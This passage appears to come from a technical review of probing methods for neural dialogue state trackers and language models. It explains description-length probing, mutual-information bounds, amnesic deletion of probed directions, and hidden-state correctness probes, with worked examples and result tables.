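High selectivity is evidence against memorisation, but the probe may still be reading a correlated property. If most callers who want Thai food also want a cheap meal, a food probe with high selectivity may partly be reading the price. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a check on probes, but they go a little too far in taking a high value to indicate that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

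### Measuring the effort a probe needs

A probe can reach the same accuracy on two trackers even if it needs far more data on one than on the other. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this effort in bits. In its setup, a sender and a receiver both have the hidden states, but only the sender has the slot labels. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels.

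If a probe gives the correct label probability p, that label costs −log₂ p bits. The receiver needs the same probe to decode the message, so the cost of the probe has to count too. One way to include it is to send the labels in blocks. The sender transmits the first block without a probe. Both sides then train identical probes on the labels sent so far, use them for the next block, and retrain. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first block, the total is

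L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1 | their hidden states),

where p_i comes from the probe trained on the first i blocks.

Take 1,000 labels for a price slot with four possible answers. Without a probe, each label costs log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

| Labels | Tracker A, bits per label | Tracker B, bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Next 300 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Last 600 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
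| Total bits | 470 | 770 |

The two probes are equally good by the last block, so comparing their final scores would show no difference. The code for tracker B is 64% longer because its probe needed more examples to reach that level.

In one experiment, Voita and Titov probed ELMo's word embeddings and predicted 93.7% of the parts of speech correctly, but 96.3% of the random labels. The real labels had a shorter description length, though, taking 173,000 bits to encode compared with 302,000 for the random ones. Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight, but their description length was never shorter.

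Description length also separates trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy does. When Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the embeddings with random ones, the probe's accuracy on parts of speech fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the description length grew from 192,000 to 294,000 bits. Measuring it would also be useful for the MultiWOZ models of Parthasarathi and colleagues. On some tasks, a probe did almost as well on an untrained LSTM as on a trained one, and these scores can't show whether training made the information easier for a probe to learn.

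### Can a hidden state contain more than the dialogue?

A simple theorem seems to undermine the whole enterprise. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the measure that Lambrechts and colleagues used for beliefs. If H(V) is the uncertainty about a slot value V in bits, and H(V | h_t) the uncertainty left after reading h_t, then the information in the hidden state is

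I(V; h_t) = H(V) − H(V | h_t),

Since the network computes h_t from the words x_1 to x_t and nothing else,

I(V; h_t) ≤ I(V; x_1, ..., x_t).

Processing a dialogue into a hidden state can lose information about the slot but cannot add any. If every dialogue leads to a different hidden state, no information is lost, because in principle someone could work back from the state to the words. Distinct dialogues almost always give distinct states when the state's entries are exact real numbers. So the hidden state of any LSTM, trained or untrained, would contain everything the caller said about food.

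Pimentel and colleagues reject the usual preference for simple probes. If a probe has an average cross-entropy of C bits per label on held-out data, then I(V; h_t) ≥ H(V) − C. For example, if the price slot has 1.8 bits of uncertainty and the probe's cross-entropy is 0.5 bits, the state contains at least 1.3 bits about the price. A probe with lower cross-entropy raises this bound, so they see no reason to prefer a simple one. They also consider it a false choice to ask whether the state encodes a property or the probe has learned the task.

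The mathematics is right, but an engineer debugging a tracker needs to know whether the network has put the value in a usable form, not the total amount of information, since the transcript already contains the value. Pimentel and colleagues accept this objection themselves. They suggest that researchers focus on how easily a probe can extract information, but say that nobody has defined this ease rigorously. Description length is one possible measure of it. *Pareto Probing* (2020) offers another, which weighs a probe's accuracy against its complexity, and shows that researchers can game either accuracy or complexity if they use it alone.

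For a belief tracker, a more concrete standard is what the rest of the network can extract. LecTrack's output layer is linear, so information that only a deep probe can recover cannot affect the current belief, though it might affect later ones through the LSTM. The booking model's decoder can use every earlier state, so a linear probe on the latest state approximates it poorly.

The inequality also limits how well a probe can score. LecTrack receives the speech recogniser's output, which is often wrong. No probe on its hidden states can recover the caller's wishes better than an ideal tracker working from the same recognised words. If a probe clearly beat every good tracker with that input, the first thing to check would be whether some calls were in both the training and the test data.

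### Reasons for a low score

A low score is weak evidence that the information is missing, because the probe may be too simple to read it, as happened with the layered codes in the GRUs that Csordás and colleagues studied. Trying progressively larger probes can reveal this problem, and control tasks or description lengths help guard against memorisation by the probe.

The network may also have changed how it encodes the information over time, as the LSTM studied by Giulianelli and colleagues did with singular and plural. Suppose one entry of the state is +1 for Thai and −1 for Italian just after the caller names a food, and the signs swap once the conversation turns to the area. A probe trained separately at either point would be perfect. But across equal numbers of states from the two points, the entry averages zero for each food, so a single linear probe trained on all of them would learn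 nothing from it.

Too little data has the same effect. Pimentel and colleagues compared how much information BERT, a transformer, and fixed word vectors give about parts of speech. In theory, BERT's states contain at least as much as the fixed vectors, because they identify the word. But the estimate for BERT was slightly lower in six of the eleven languages, with the largest gap, 4.2% of the total uncertainty, in Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set.

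The problem is worse for the value probes on MultiWOZ. With 1,060 values and 256 numbers per state, a linear probe would have to learn about 271,000 weights from roughly 8,400 dialogues. One useful check would be to train the probe on a quarter, a half and all of the data. If the score is still rising when all the data is used, the amount of data is limiting it.

Mistakenly low probe readings can also lead to a wrong diagnosis. In *Lost with a Map*, the smallest Qwen model left 687 constraints out of its queries. Dokme and Heck attributed 230 of these omissions to weak information about the slot, because their slot probe read it as inactive. The probe makes a fair number of mistakes, so some of the 230 may have had other causes.

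### Removing what the probe finds

A network can encode information that its task never required. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained LSTMs to classify whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so knowing the tense could not help. A probe on the final hidden state still distinguished past from present 78.4% of the time, compared with 80.4% for an LSTM trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Pretrained word vectors explain a good part of this. When the researchers started a similar LSTM with random word vectors, the probe's score fell from 74.6% to 63.0%.

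The equivalent test for a belief tracker would be to train it on calls in which every caller wants a cheap restaurant, then probe it for price on ordinary calls. A high score would show that the hidden state can contain information about price even if the tracker never needed it in training.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test use directly by removing the information and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. They train a linear probe, delete the directions it reads, train another probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe beats the most common label. For a single direction w, the deletion is

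h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w.

In the toy area model used earlier for LecTrack, h was (2, −1), which gave north a score of 2 and south a score of −1. The direction that separates them is w = (1, −1). Since w·h = 3 and w·w = 2, h′ = (2, −1) − 1.5 × (1, −1) = (0.5, 0.5). North and south now both score 0.5, so the scores no longer distinguish them.

Elazar and colleagues applied this to BERT and measured how often it predicted the right word. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

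| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions deleted | Word accuracy before | After deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe can detect the start of a phrase quite well, but deleting that information did no harm when BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, deletion lowered its performance by 0.8 points. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from deletion, though six is a small sample for a correlation.

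Deletion can easily remove more than its target. To erase a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object, Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 of BERT's 768 directions. BERT's accuracy at predicting words fell to 7.1%, but deleting the same number of random directions also lowered it to 12.3%. As a second check for such damage, they gave the model back the correct labels and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully when they had deleted parts of speech, grouped into 12 classes, but only to 73.8% when they had deleted grammatical roles, so that deletion had destroyed other information too.

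Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests with methods that delete fewer directions. Mean projection, for example, deletes one direction per class, from the average of all other states to the average of that class. BERT's word accuracy before any deletion was 94.1%.

| Property | Original method | Random, same number | Mean projection | Random, same number |
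|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

With the original method, random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion in two of the three cases, so those two results don't show whether BERT uses the property. With mean projection, targeted deletion did more damage in all three. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property, gave similar results.

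Even a small deletion can remove correlated information. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that probes gave weight to other features even under conditions that strongly favoured learning only the intended concept. If a tracker usually associates Thai food with cheap prices, deleting the price information would also blur the food information. Linear deletion also leaves information that is encoded non-linearly, and the rest of the network may rebuild what was deleted. When Elazar and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points.

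These problems are worse in a small recurrent tracker. In LecTrack, price takes up at most four of the state's 100 directions, so deleting it is feasible. Food could take up most of them, so deleting it would leave little of the state.

### Do hidden states reveal more than the output?

A probe is worth using only if it adds information beyond the model's answer and, where it is visible, as it often is, the probability the model gives that answer. Several papers from late 2026 test whether probes do this on question answering and mathematics.

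In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took fifty questions with known answers and computed the average difference between a model's hidden states for right and wrong answers. They scored each new answer by how far its hidden state lay along the direction of this difference. On 1,999 pairs of a science question and a possible answer, these scores had an AUROC of .693 for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, compared with .578 for the model's own probabilities. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives .5.

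The comparison favours the direction because it was fitted on fifty labelled questions, while the model's probabilities used none. A fairer baseline would be a classifier trained on the same questions using only the wording of the answers, but the main comparisons don't include one. The direction's advantage also disappeared when a model wrote its own answers. Using the direction to pick the best of five answers gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer and 46.7% for a perfect choice. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the change from short, uniform answers to long, varied ones.

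*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with a text-only baseline at predicting whether Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters would solve hard mathematics problems. The probe had an AUROC of .81 for both models. The baseline, a classifier that used eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checked its work, got .78 and .77. The probe's lead fell short of the .05 margin the researchers had set in advance, but combining the two methods improved the prediction.

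They also tried to find the step after which a failed solution could no longer recover. In ten runs on the smaller model, a probe trained to find this step never beat a rule that used only the length of the solution. The hidden states may still contain the answer, since the labels for this step were noisy and, for about half of the solutions, the state saved for the last step came from an earlier one.

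Rankings from a probe call for caution because they can depend on how the probe was trained. In the same study, some failures came from one fatal step, and others remained recoverable to the end. For the larger model, the first probe scored a fatal-step failure above a recoverable one 76% of the time. Another probe, trained differently on the same hidden states, did so only 40% of the time.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, label hidden states by their effect on a model's answer. They had a model reason step by step, copied one of its hidden states into a second run that had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was right. A linear probe predicted this outcome with an average AUROC of .84 for Llama 3.1 8B and .80 for Qwen 2.5 7B across 25 tasks. They kept all the states from a question on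 the same side of the split because states from one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated.

The researchers then built a direction for each question from the states that had led to correct answers and those that had led to wrong ones, and rotated the state of the immediate-answer run to match it. Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, above the 69% it achieved by reasoning step by step. But the researchers needed the correct answer to each question to know which states had worked. When they averaged the directions over a whole task, accuracy fell back to 46%. The experiment shows that the model can turn the right state into the right answer, but there is no way yet to find that state without already knowing the answer.

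A dialogue model's output can be more accurate than a probe on its hidden state. In *Lost with a Map*, Llama-70B usually chose the current value after a user had changed it, while the probe did little better than guessing.

### The cases compared

The six main cases differ in nearly every respect that affects how to interpret a score:

| Case | Training signal | Attention | What the readout gives | Baseline | Training and test dialogues | Intervention |
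|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LecTrack, 2015 | Slot labels | No | Slot values, from its own output layer | Other trackers | Separate | None |
| Hybrid tracker, 2015 | Slot labels | No | Slot values, from its table | Other trackers | Separate | None |
| Twenty-questions agent, 2016 | Rewards, plus labels for the latest answer | No | Guess count and similarity of past answers | Earlier copies of the agent | No separation by game mentioned | None |
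| Booking model, 2018 | Next system utterance | Yes | Slot values after every word | None | No request in both | None |
| MultiWOZ models, 2020–2021 | Next utterance | With and without | Slots and values | Untrained networks | Separate | None |
| Language models, 2026 | General text and instructions | Yes | Slots before the query, values at several positions | Other positions, shuffled labels | Separate | Blocking and swapping stated values |

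The booking model has the most obvious gap, because nobody has reported the accuracy of always predicting its most common label. Random guessing among five cuisines gives 20%, but the probes made a prediction at every word, including words before the user had named a cuisine. If "not given yet" was one of the labels and covered 40% of the words, a probe could ignore the hidden state, always predict that label, and score 40%, above the reported 31.3%. Counting the labels would show whether this is the case, without any training.

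A fuller experiment would repeat the count at each distance from the mention, fitting separate probes each time to the trained encoder and to one with random weights. If the random encoder still held the cuisine ten words after the mention and the trained one did not, training had caused the encoder to drop it.

The value probes on MultiWOZ need a similar baseline for each slot. *Counterfactual Matters* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) reports that Cambridge makes up 47% of the departure stations for trains in the test data, so a probe could do well on that slot by learning which station is most common. Huang and colleagues replaced the values in the test dialogues with others from the list of possible values and changed the labels to match. Three trackers' accuracy fell from about 50% to between 16% and 18%. In the tracker they examined most closely, the part that classifies slots stayed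 97% accurate, while the accuracy of the part that produces values fell from 89% to 57%.

Running a fixed probe on dialogues whose slot values have been replaced would show whether its predictions follow the new values or stay with the usual ones. The replacements should be common in the training data. Otherwise, unfamiliar names could cause any drop in accuracy.

An intervention would also be simple in the plain MultiWOZ LSTM, whose decoder receives only the encoder's final state. A researcher could delete from that state the information that the user has given a hotel price, and see whether the system asks for the price again. Deleting random directions would show how often the system repeats the question for other reasons.

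For the twenty-questions agent, the main problem is that similar states may reflect the order of the questions instead of the answers. Pimentel and colleagues measure how much a representation adds to a simpler baseline, and their method could be adapted here. One probe would receive only the turn number and the list of questions asked, and another would also receive the hidden state. If yes and no are equally likely, the first probe needs about 1 bit for each past answer. If the second needs 0.2 bits, the state adds 0.8 bits of information about each answer. All turns from the same game would have to be in either the training set or the test set, not divided between them.

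Deletion in LecTrack would reveal little through its effect on the current belief, since the output layer reads the deleted directions directly. The effect on later beliefs would be more informative. After the caller says "cheap", a researcher could delete the price from the hidden state alone, from the cell state alone, or from both, and then let the call continue. If the belief in "cheap" returns after deletion from the hidden state alone but not from the cell state alone, the cell state was carrying it.

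Nobody has altered the slot information that the probe reads just before the query in the 2026 language models. Mean projection would need to remove only one direction to erase whether the user has set the area, because that is a yes-or-no property. The researcher would remove that direction at that position and throughout the query, then count how often the query omits the area but keeps the food and price.
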